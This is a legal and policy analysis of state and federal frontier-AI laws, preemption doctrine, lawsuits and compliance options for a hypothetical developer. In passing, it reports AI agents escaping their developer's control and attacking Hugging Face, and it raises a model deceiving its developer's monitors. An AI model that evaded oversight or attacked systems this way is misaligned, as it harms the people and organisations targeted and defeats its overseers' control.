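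A safety framework can also hurt the developer that wrote it in a negligence case. Courts often let juries consider a company's own safety rules as evidence of what reasonable care requires, although breaking those rules does not by itself prove negligence. If the hospital's attacker had been a model that had not undergone a test its developer's framework required, the family's lawyer would show the jury that requirement.

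Losing the frontier laws would still weaken these consumer-law claims. Under SB 53, a state only has to show that a large developer broke its framework, while under consumer law it also has to show that the statement was likely to mislead, and often that it mattered to customers. A developer with no legal duty to publish could also take its framework down. Its lawyers might well recommend that, to avoid making promises it could be accused of breaking, though its reputation and customers would give it reasons to keep the framework public.

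### When federal law displaces lawsuits as well

A federal frontier law could preempt some of these claims even if Congress meant to keep them. Two Supreme Court decisions show which kinds of claims survive.

In *Geier v. American Honda* (2000), a savings clause failed to protect a negligence suit over a car without an airbag. Federal regulators had considered requiring airbags in every new car but decided against it because they worried about cost and a public backlash and wanted to compare the alternatives. The Court held 5–4 that a verdict for Alexis Geier, whose 1987 Accord had no airbag, would defeat the regulators' plan.

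In *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009), the Supreme Court upheld a jury award against a drug manufacturer by 6 votes to 3. Diana Levine had lost her forearm to gangrene after a clinic injected Wyeth's anti-nausea drug in a way that let it reach an artery. She argued that Wyeth should have warned against that method, and Wyeth answered that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had approved its label. FDA rules allowed a manufacturer to strengthen a warning first and seek approval afterward, so Wyeth could have obeyed both federal and state law. The Court also found no sign that the FDA had deliberately decided against a stronger warning.

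The cases differed in what the regulator had decided. In *Geier*, the carmaker's freedom to leave out airbags was part of the federal plan. In *Wyeth*, the approved label was a minimum, so a stricter state duty did not undo any federal choice. The extent of federal regulation mattered less, since the state claim survived in *Wyeth* even though few products get closer federal review than prescription drugs.

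Suppose Congress passes a frontier law with a savings clause for generally applicable law, and the Commerce Department writes the rules:

- Commerce requires developers to test models for bioweapons knowledge. A jury finds that a reasonable developer would also have blocked certain answers. The verdict should survive under *Wyeth*, because nothing stopped the developer from doing more.
- Commerce considers making developers withhold models with strong hacking skills, then decides against it so that hospitals can use them to find their own weaknesses. A hospital attacked with such a model sues, claiming that the developer should never have released it. The developer would have a good argument under *Geier*.
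- Commerce must approve any change to a model's safeguards in advance. The developer could say that it was powerless to add the safeguard that the victims wanted. That argument succeeded for makers of generic drugs in 2011, because federal law did not let them change their labels on their own.

The FRONTIER Act would have private organizations judge whether the largest developers' safety plans are good enough. Developers would probably present a favorable judgment as federal approval, but that should not be enough to block a lawsuit. In Wyeth v. Levine, even the FDA's own approval of a drug's label did not block a state failure-to-warn claim against the manufacturer.

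Consumer-protection suits are the most likely to survive. Federal law restricts state regulation of cigarette advertising, but in *Altria v. Good* (2008) the Supreme Court let Maine smokers sue over "light" cigarettes because their claim rested on a general duty not to deceive. In 2001, however, the Court barred a state-law claim that a company had lied to the FDA, because the agency polices fraud against itself. If a federal law moved safety reports from public websites to confidential filings with the Commerce Department, state officials could lose some of their best evidence of deception.

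A broadly worded savings clause would reduce the risk from *Geier*, but Congress would protect state lawsuits most reliably by stating that meeting federal standards does not bar them, even when a verdict would interfere with a federal policy.

### Can lawsuits replace rules set in advance?

There is a serious argument for relying on lawsuits. Legislators cannot predict how a new technology will fail, whereas a jury knows what happened. The developer understands its own model better than any regulator, so it makes sense to let it choose its precautions and pay for its mistakes. General law also covers events that the frontier statutes miss. The Hugging Face attack hurt nobody physically, so of the four kinds of incident in SB 53, only the one for deception clearly has a chance of applying. Bonta could still sue over it under general law. During his investigation, OpenAI told his office that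 it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times in testing, more than it had disclosed publicly, according to KPBS's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026).

But victims have to find out who harmed them. Even OpenAI, by its own account, learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it, days later. If the agents had attacked a small clinic with no security staff, perhaps nobody would have traced them. California also complains that OpenAI answered its subpoenas mostly with blog posts, public information and redacted messages. If a state attorney general can't get the details, a bereaved family is unlikely to get them quickly.

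Causation is even harder to prove when a person misuses a model. If someone releases a virus after asking three chatbots for help and reading two textbooks, each developer will say that its answers made no difference, and the attacker may have deleted the conversations.

The biggest problem with relying on liability is that a catastrophe could cause far more damage than the developer could pay for. Suppose a developer worth $100 billion has a model with a 1% chance of causing $2 trillion in damage. The expected harm is $20 billion, but the company can lose at most $100 billion, so its expected loss is only $1 billion. A purely self-interested owner would spend no more than that on prevention. If the model killed most of the potential plaintiffs, the company might not be sued at all. Insurance normally helps close the gap between harm and liability, since insurers charge risky clients more.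 But Anthropic's November share-offering documents warn that the whole insurance industry may be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident, according to a suit by nonprofits, Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026).

Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, has proposed a partial fix. Under his proposal, when a small accident reveals that a company was taking an uninsurable risk, juries would add punitive damages based on the disaster that could have happened. The Hugging Face attack would be an obvious candidate for such damages. But the Supreme Court has suggested that punitive damages should rarely exceed nine times the compensation, so a small accident would usually bring a small penalty.

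Plaintiffs can also ask a court to block dangerous conduct before it causes harm. The Irreplaceable Education Fund and three other nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX on November 12 to halt further development, according to LAist's *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026). Private plaintiffs under California's Unfair Competition Law must have lost money or property. The state's supreme court ruled in 2023 that an organization can meet this test by spending its own resources to respond to the practice it challenges, which gives the nonprofits a possible basis for standing. Lawyers who spoke to Law360 for *Sue To Stop AI Armageddon?* were cautious about suing before a disaster occurs.

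If such a suit succeeded, a trial judge would have to decide what counts as safe enough, without technical staff or a published standard. West Virginia's case is in Mason County Circuit Court, and an order from that court against building self-improving models would bind OpenAI's researchers in San Francisco. OpenAI would object that West Virginia was regulating conduct in California, a stronger argument than it has against a law that only requires a safety plan. A judge in Arkansas might set different terms, so lawsuits could also create the kind of patchwork that companies object to in state rules.

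## What happens to a developer's duties under each outcome?

A developer has to decide what to publish and file in 2027 before the courts or Congress settle which state duties will last. One hypothetical developer, Mesquite, has its headquarters in Texas, users in every state and $2 billion in annual revenue. It trained its main model with 3 × 10^26 computing operations, three times the states' threshold. It spent $3 billion on AI over the past three years and plans to release a new model in May 2027.

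### Mesquite's duties on January 1, 2027

Texas has no frontier-model law, but Mesquite is a large frontier developer under the laws of California, New York and Illinois.

- California already requires it to publish and follow a safety framework, report critical safety incidents within 15 days, send the state summaries of risks from internal use, and run an anonymous channel for whistleblowers.
- New York starts requiring a framework, internal-use summaries and 72-hour incident reports that day. Mesquite must also have registered with DIGIT by then.
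- Illinois starts requiring registration, 72-hour incident reports, internal-use summaries and a whistleblower channel. Its framework and audit duties begin on January 1, 2028.

New York's current guidance calls for internal-use summaries within 30 days of the end of each calendar quarter, according to National Law Review, so Mesquite's summary for January through March is due on April 30. In May it must publish a transparency report for the new model, and one report can satisfy all three states.

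### Changing one thing at a time

**A broad First Amendment ruling.** If the Ninth Circuit rules broadly for xAI in March 2027, Mesquite would still have to obey SB 53 until a court blocked that law too or the attorney general stopped enforcing it, because the case concerns AB 2013. Trial judges in California would have to follow the opinion at once, but the ruling takes longer to bind the parties. They have 14 days to seek a rehearing, and the court returns the case to the trial judge seven days after that period ends or after it refuses a rehearing, according to Legal 500's *California Climate Disclosure Laws* (2026). Someone would then have to challenge SB 53. xAI waited 47 days for a ruling on its request for an injunction against AB 2013, so a similar request against SB 53 could succeed by the summer. Mesquite would keep its framework on its website anyway, because New York would still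 require it.

**An injunction won by a competitor alone.** Mesquite's duties would not change. In a recent Oklahoma case, for example, a federal judge blocked a state law requiring disclosures from proxy advisers, which advise investors on how to vote at shareholder meetings. The order, issued on October 31, 2026, one day before the law took effect, protects only the two firms that sued, ISS and Glass Lewis (Simpson Thacher, 2026). If a competitor won a similar order against New York, Mesquite could file its own suit and cite the ruling. The state could also choose to stop enforcing its law against any developer.

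Filing **a federal suit against New York** would not end any of a developer's duties. The Justice Department sued New York over its climate law in May 2025 and won almost 17 months later. At that pace, a suit filed in February 2027 would end in mid-2028, although a judge could grant a preliminary injunction sooner. A federal win would probably protect Mesquite, because the federal government would need an order covering every developer to get complete relief. Mesquite would no longer have to register in New York, but it would still have to report to Illinois within 72 hours of an incident and publish a framework under California law.

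**A three-year federal ceiling.** Suppose Congress passes a law modeled on the June 2026 draft and the president signs it on July 1, 2027. The states could no longer enforce most of their frontier duties, and Mesquite would follow the federal ones instead. But the states would not have repealed their laws, so unless Congress renewed the ceiling, the federal duties would expire on July 1, 2030 and the state duties would return. Illinois's audit requirement would then apply to Mesquite for the first time, two and a half years after its original start date. Mesquite would have to keep its state compliance procedures ready for three years or rebuild them in 2030.

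**A federal floor.** Congress could instead combine the duties in the FRONTIER Act with Representative Trahan's plan to preempt only weaker state laws. Mesquite's $3 billion in AI spending would make it a large frontier developer under the federal law, so it would have to register with the Commerce Department, hire an auditor, and report incidents to Commerce within 72 hours. The federal law would preempt California's weaker 15-day rule, but probably not New York's and Illinois's 72-hour rules, which are as strict as the federal one. Mesquite would have more work at first, though Illinois could accept compliance with the federal law as compliance with its own, since both would require audits.

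The table assumes that a court applies the First Amendment ruling to SB 53, and that a federal suit defeats New York's whole law.

| Duty | Broad First Amendment ruling | Competitor's injunction | Federal win against New York | Three-year ceiling | Floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publish a framework | Probably ended in California; kept in New York | Kept | Ended in New York; kept in California | Changed to a federal duty | Kept; federal duty added |
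| Follow the framework | Kept | Kept | Ended in New York; kept in California | Changed to a federal duty | Kept; federal duty added |
| Transparency report | Uncertain in California; kept elsewhere | Kept | Ended in New York; kept elsewhere | Uncertain | Kept; federal duty added |
| Incident reports | Kept | Kept | Ended in New York; kept elsewhere | Changed: federal report within 15 days | Changed: 72 hours everywhere |
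| Internal-use summaries | Uncertain in California; kept elsewhere | Kept | Ended in New York; kept elsewhere | Probably ended | Probably kept |
| Registration | Kept | Kept | Ended in New York; kept in Illinois | Probably ended | Probably kept; federal duty added |
| Illinois audit from 2028 | Kept | Kept | Kept | Changed: federal audits twice a year | Changed: federal audit added |
| Whistleblower protection | Kept | Kept | Kept | Changed to a federal protection | Probably kept |
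| Likely speed | Ruling in 2027, then months to reach SB 53 | Weeks to months after a suit | Mid-2028 | Unlikely in 2027; state duties end at signing | 2027 at the earliest; federal duties phase in |

The Ninth Circuit will probably act first because it has already heard xAI's appeal. If a competitor sued, its case could move quickly. In Minnesota, xAI got its injunction 67 days after filing, and in Colorado it took 18 days because the state agreed to a pause. The timing of a new federal law is harder to predict because it probably depends on a deal between the new Congress and Trump.

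Mesquite writes one framework for all its customers, so in practice it can take the framework down only once no state requires its publication. Several of these outcomes would change Mesquite's filings without changing what the public sees.

### Why companies have trouble planning

Courts in different regions may disagree. The judge in the Oklahoma case followed others who had blocked proxy-adviser laws in Kansas, Indiana and Texas. Those laws were easier to challenge than a safety-plan requirement because they placed special burdens on advice to vote against company management. But Indiana is in the same federal circuit as Illinois, while New York's circuit has been friendlier to required disclosures, so courts could strike down Mesquite's publication duty in Illinois and uphold the same duty in New York.

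A developer headquartered in Texas probably couldn't sue New York's officials in a more favorable court there, because a company normally has to sue them in New York. In 2020 the Fifth Circuit, which covers Texas, let a Texas company sue New Jersey's attorney general in Texas, but he had sent the company a cease-and-desist letter.

An appeals court can also suspend an injunction within days. On October 6, 2021, a federal judge blocked Texas's ban on most abortions after about six weeks of pregnancy, and an appeals court let enforcement resume two days later. A developer that dismissed its compliance staff after an injunction could soon need them again.

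California's climate-disclosure laws produced an even tighter schedule. On November 9, 2026, the Ninth Circuit upheld the requirement to report Scope 1 and 2 emissions, and the reports were due the next day. National Law Review's *Split Decision* (2026) told readers to "file today." Companies that had counted on the court to block the requirement had one day to prepare their reports.

Those companies also can't take the information back. California plans to make the filed data public, and WilmerHale warns that the whole law could still fall. A developer has the same problem with a safety framework, because if a court strikes down the duty to publish, journalists, competitors and plaintiffs' lawyers will already have copies.

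### How SB 261's reporting duty switched on and off

SB 261, the California law on climate-related financial risk, is the closest precedent for Mesquite's position. Like the frontier-model laws, it requires companies with more than $500 million in revenue to publish a risk assessment. The California Air Resources Board (CARB) enforces it.

| Date | Event | Duty to report |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Governor Newsom signs the law, with the first reports due on January 1, 2026 | On |
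| August 13, 2025 | A trial judge refuses to block it | Still on |
| November 18, 2025 | The Ninth Circuit blocks enforcement during the appeal | Off for the plaintiffs' members, unclear for others |
| December 1, 2025 | CARB announces that it will not enforce the January 1 deadline | Off for everyone |
| November 9, 2026 | The Ninth Circuit finds the law probably unconstitutional | Off |

The November 2025 order came without explanation, six weeks before the deadline, according to Morrison Foerster's *Ninth Circuit Enjoins Enforcement of California Climate Disclosure Law SB 261* (2025). The business groups had asked for protection only for their own members, according to Farella Braun + Martel's *Ninth Circuit Grants Motion To Enjoin Enforcement of SB 261 Pending Appeal*. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Climate Disclosure Rules in Flux After Ninth Circuit Pauses SB 261* (2025) described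 the order's effect on other companies as unclear. It remained unclear for 13 days, until CARB settled the question with its own announcement. A state can therefore extend to a whole industry the relief that only the plaintiffs won in court, though New York has little reason to do so for AI developers.

During the pause, companies had no guarantee of much notice if the duty returned. Foley & Lardner's *Ninth Circuit Stays Enforcement of California Climate Disclosure Law SB 261* warned that the law might take effect as soon as the court ruled. But CARB promised on its page *Climate-Related Financial Risk* to provide more information after the appeal, including a new reporting date if appropriate. Meanwhile, it kept preparing to enforce the law. CARB approved its first regulations in February 2026, subject to further work on an exemption for insurers, according to DLA Piper's *Early SB 261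 compliance trends* (2026).

CARB also invited voluntary reports, and few companies sent them:

- Carbon Pulse's *Only 1% of companies voluntarily disclose climate risk in California* (2026) counted just over 50 by January 9, 2026.
- DLA Piper counted more than 130 by February 19.
- Governance & Accountability Institute's *G&A and Ceres Research Finds Lessons in Initial Voluntary Reports* (2026) analyzed 154 available in early May.

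If the law covers about 2,675 companies, 154 reports would account for roughly 6% of them. The true share may be somewhat higher, because a parent company can report for its subsidiaries and some companies may have published a report without sending it to CARB. Even so, most companies evidently stopped or postponed their reports once nobody could penalize them.

Many of the companies that did report wrote new documents. Bogas and Mackenthun's review for the accounting firm PwC, *California SB 261*, covered close to 100 reports and found that 63% were the company's first climate-risk report. DLA Piper found that 73% of companies wrote a report specifically for California. Most were large, established businesses with global operations. About 88% followed an international framework for climate reporting, while only 6% cited the European Union's sustainability-reporting rules.

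Mesquite's competitors would probably be more willing to report than these companies were, because there are few of them and most published safety frameworks before any state required them to. A smaller developer that has never published one may behave more like the 94%.

### Can a state fine a company for what it did during an injunction?

Suppose a court blocks New York's framework duty on March 1, 2027, and Mesquite takes its framework down. An appeals court reverses the order on September 1. New York can enforce the duty from then on, but nobody knows for certain whether it can also fine Mesquite for the six months in between.

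The Supreme Court came closest to answering this question in *Edgar v. MITE* (1982), which concerned Illinois's corporate takeover law. On February 2, 1979, a trial judge issued a preliminary injunction against the law. Three days later, the company MITE violated the law by advertising a takeover offer in *The Wall Street Journal*. MITE then dropped the offer, so the justices had to decide whether the case was moot.

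Justice Stevens thought that Illinois could still prosecute MITE if the law turned out to be valid, because federal judges had "no power to grant such blanket dispensation" from a valid law. Justice Marshall, joined by Justice Brennan, thought that an injunction should give complete immunity for anything done while it was in force, because otherwise a company that won in court would be afraid to act on its victory. The Court did not choose between these views and has not settled the question since.

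*The Partial Birth Abortion Ban Act, Part Two* (Amar, 2003) finds problems with both positions. Stevens's reasoning could apply even to a permanent injunction, so a company might risk punishment for years after winning. Marshall never explained where judges get the power to excuse violations of a law that proves to be valid. Amar suggests that the Due Process Clause might supply it, since people need fair notice of what the law forbids. The Supreme Court has protected people who relied on its own earlier decisions but has been much less willing to protect reliance on lower-court decisions. Amar also thinks a preliminary injunction is a weaker basis for reliance than a permanent one, because the judge has decided only that the challenger is likely to win.

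Developers have a better argument under *Oklahoma Operating Co. v. Love* (1920), because it involved a business challenging a regulation. A laundry company contested the prices a state commission had set for it. The Supreme Court held that even if the prices proved lawful, a judge should block penalties that built up during the case, provided the company had reasonable grounds for its challenge. Mesquite could make the same argument about a serious First Amendment claim.

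Some state lawmakers have tried to remove this protection. *The Enduring Protection of Prospective Relief* (Yeomans, 2023) describes a provision in the Texas abortion law that allowed lawsuits over conduct during an injunction if a higher court later lifted it. Partly because of this provision, many Texas clinics kept turning away patients past six weeks of pregnancy when an injunction paused the law for two days in 2021. SB 53 and the RAISE Act have no such provision.

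New York could seek up to $1 million for a missing framework if it is a first violation. If the state counted each of the 184 days as a separate violation, the theoretical maximum would be $550 million. That reading of the RAISE Act is weak, because the law sets a daily penalty for failing to register but not in its main penalty clause.

Mesquite could avoid most of this risk by getting a written promise from the state not to enforce the law over violations during the injunction. Colorado's agreement with xAI covers violations during the pause, so xAI does not have to rely on Marshall's view. Stevens doubted that federal judges could grant this kind of immunity, but a state can agree not to enforce its own law. CARB's promise not to enforce the January 2026 deadline gave companies similar protection. Without such a promise, Mesquite could keep its framework posted during the injunction, which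 would cost almost nothing.

### Three ways to comply

Mesquite could follow the strictest state rule on each point everywhere, including Illinois's audit requirement. If this took five employees at $300,000 each, it would spend $1.5 million a year plus the audit fee. It would have little exposure to fines, and its routine would barely change if one state's law stopped applying. However, it would publish more than some states require, and each extra promise would add to its legal exposure.

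If Mesquite complied with each state's law separately, it could take 15 days to report an incident to California and leave models with no connection to New York out of its New York filings. This would save little, because it needs the same framework in both states and would have to pay lawyers to track the differences. Its separate reports to the three states about one incident could also contradict each other. Leaving the three states would cost far more. About 21% of Americans live there, so Mesquite could lose roughly $420 million in revenue if its sales are proportional to population. California's law might still apply, because it has no clause limiting it to models used in the state.

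**Wait.** Waiting worked for companies covered by SB 261 because a court and then the regulator had suspended the duty. No court has suspended the frontier-model laws, so a company that waits is breaking them. Suppose Mesquite published nothing and did not register during 2027:

| Omission | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|
| No framework in California or New York | $2 million |
| No transparency report for the May model in any of the three states | $5 million |
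| No registration in New York or Illinois for a year | $730,000 |
| Total | $7.73 million |

That is about 0.4% of its revenue, and it leaves out the missing internal-use summaries. A state might seek much less, but the maximum is several times the cost of the staff in the first strategy. Mesquite would also attract attention from the attorneys general who are already suing OpenAI.

The first strategy is best for duties already in force. Waiting makes sense for Illinois's audit requirement, which does not start until 2028 and which a federal law might replace. Mesquite could interview auditors in mid-2027 and sign a contract that lets it cancel if the duty ends.

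### What AI companies have done, and what they would keep doing

The largest developers have mostly chosen to comply. In December 2025, shortly before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework for the law and kept its older Responsible Scaling Policy as a separate voluntary document. OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI also published frameworks before the law took effect. OpenAI and Anthropic are among the companies that must register in New York by January 1, according to The Paypers.

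Keeping the SB 53 compliance document separate from the voluntary policy, as Anthropic does, helps a company that expects the law to change. If SB 53 were no longer enforceable, Anthropic could withdraw the compliance document and keep its voluntary policy unchanged. The separation also lets a company argue that a state can fine it only for breaking the compliance document, so the public should check which document contains a particular promise.

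Voluntary commitments would probably keep some kind of framework in place. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI, promised to publish frameworks for managing severe risks. No regulator enforces that promise, and a company can rewrite its framework whenever it likes.

European rules would keep companies doing more of the work. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses systemic risk, a threshold one-tenth of the states'. Developers that offer such models in the EU must assess and reduce those risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. A code of practice explains how to comply. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed it in 2025, and xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta refused to sign but must still obey the Act.

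The EU can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For Mesquite, 3% would be $60 million, 20 times New York's highest penalty for a single violation. If Mesquite sells in Europe, the risk of that fine is a stronger reason to keep testing its models than any of the state laws provides.

The European system would be a poor substitute for the public documents and reports that Americans would lose. Under the code, developers send their frameworks and model reports to the EU's AI Office and publish summaries only where that helps to assess or reduce the risks. They also report serious incidents to European officials. A model that deceived its developer's monitors without causing harm might not count as a serious incident, although New York and Illinois could require a report within 72 hours.
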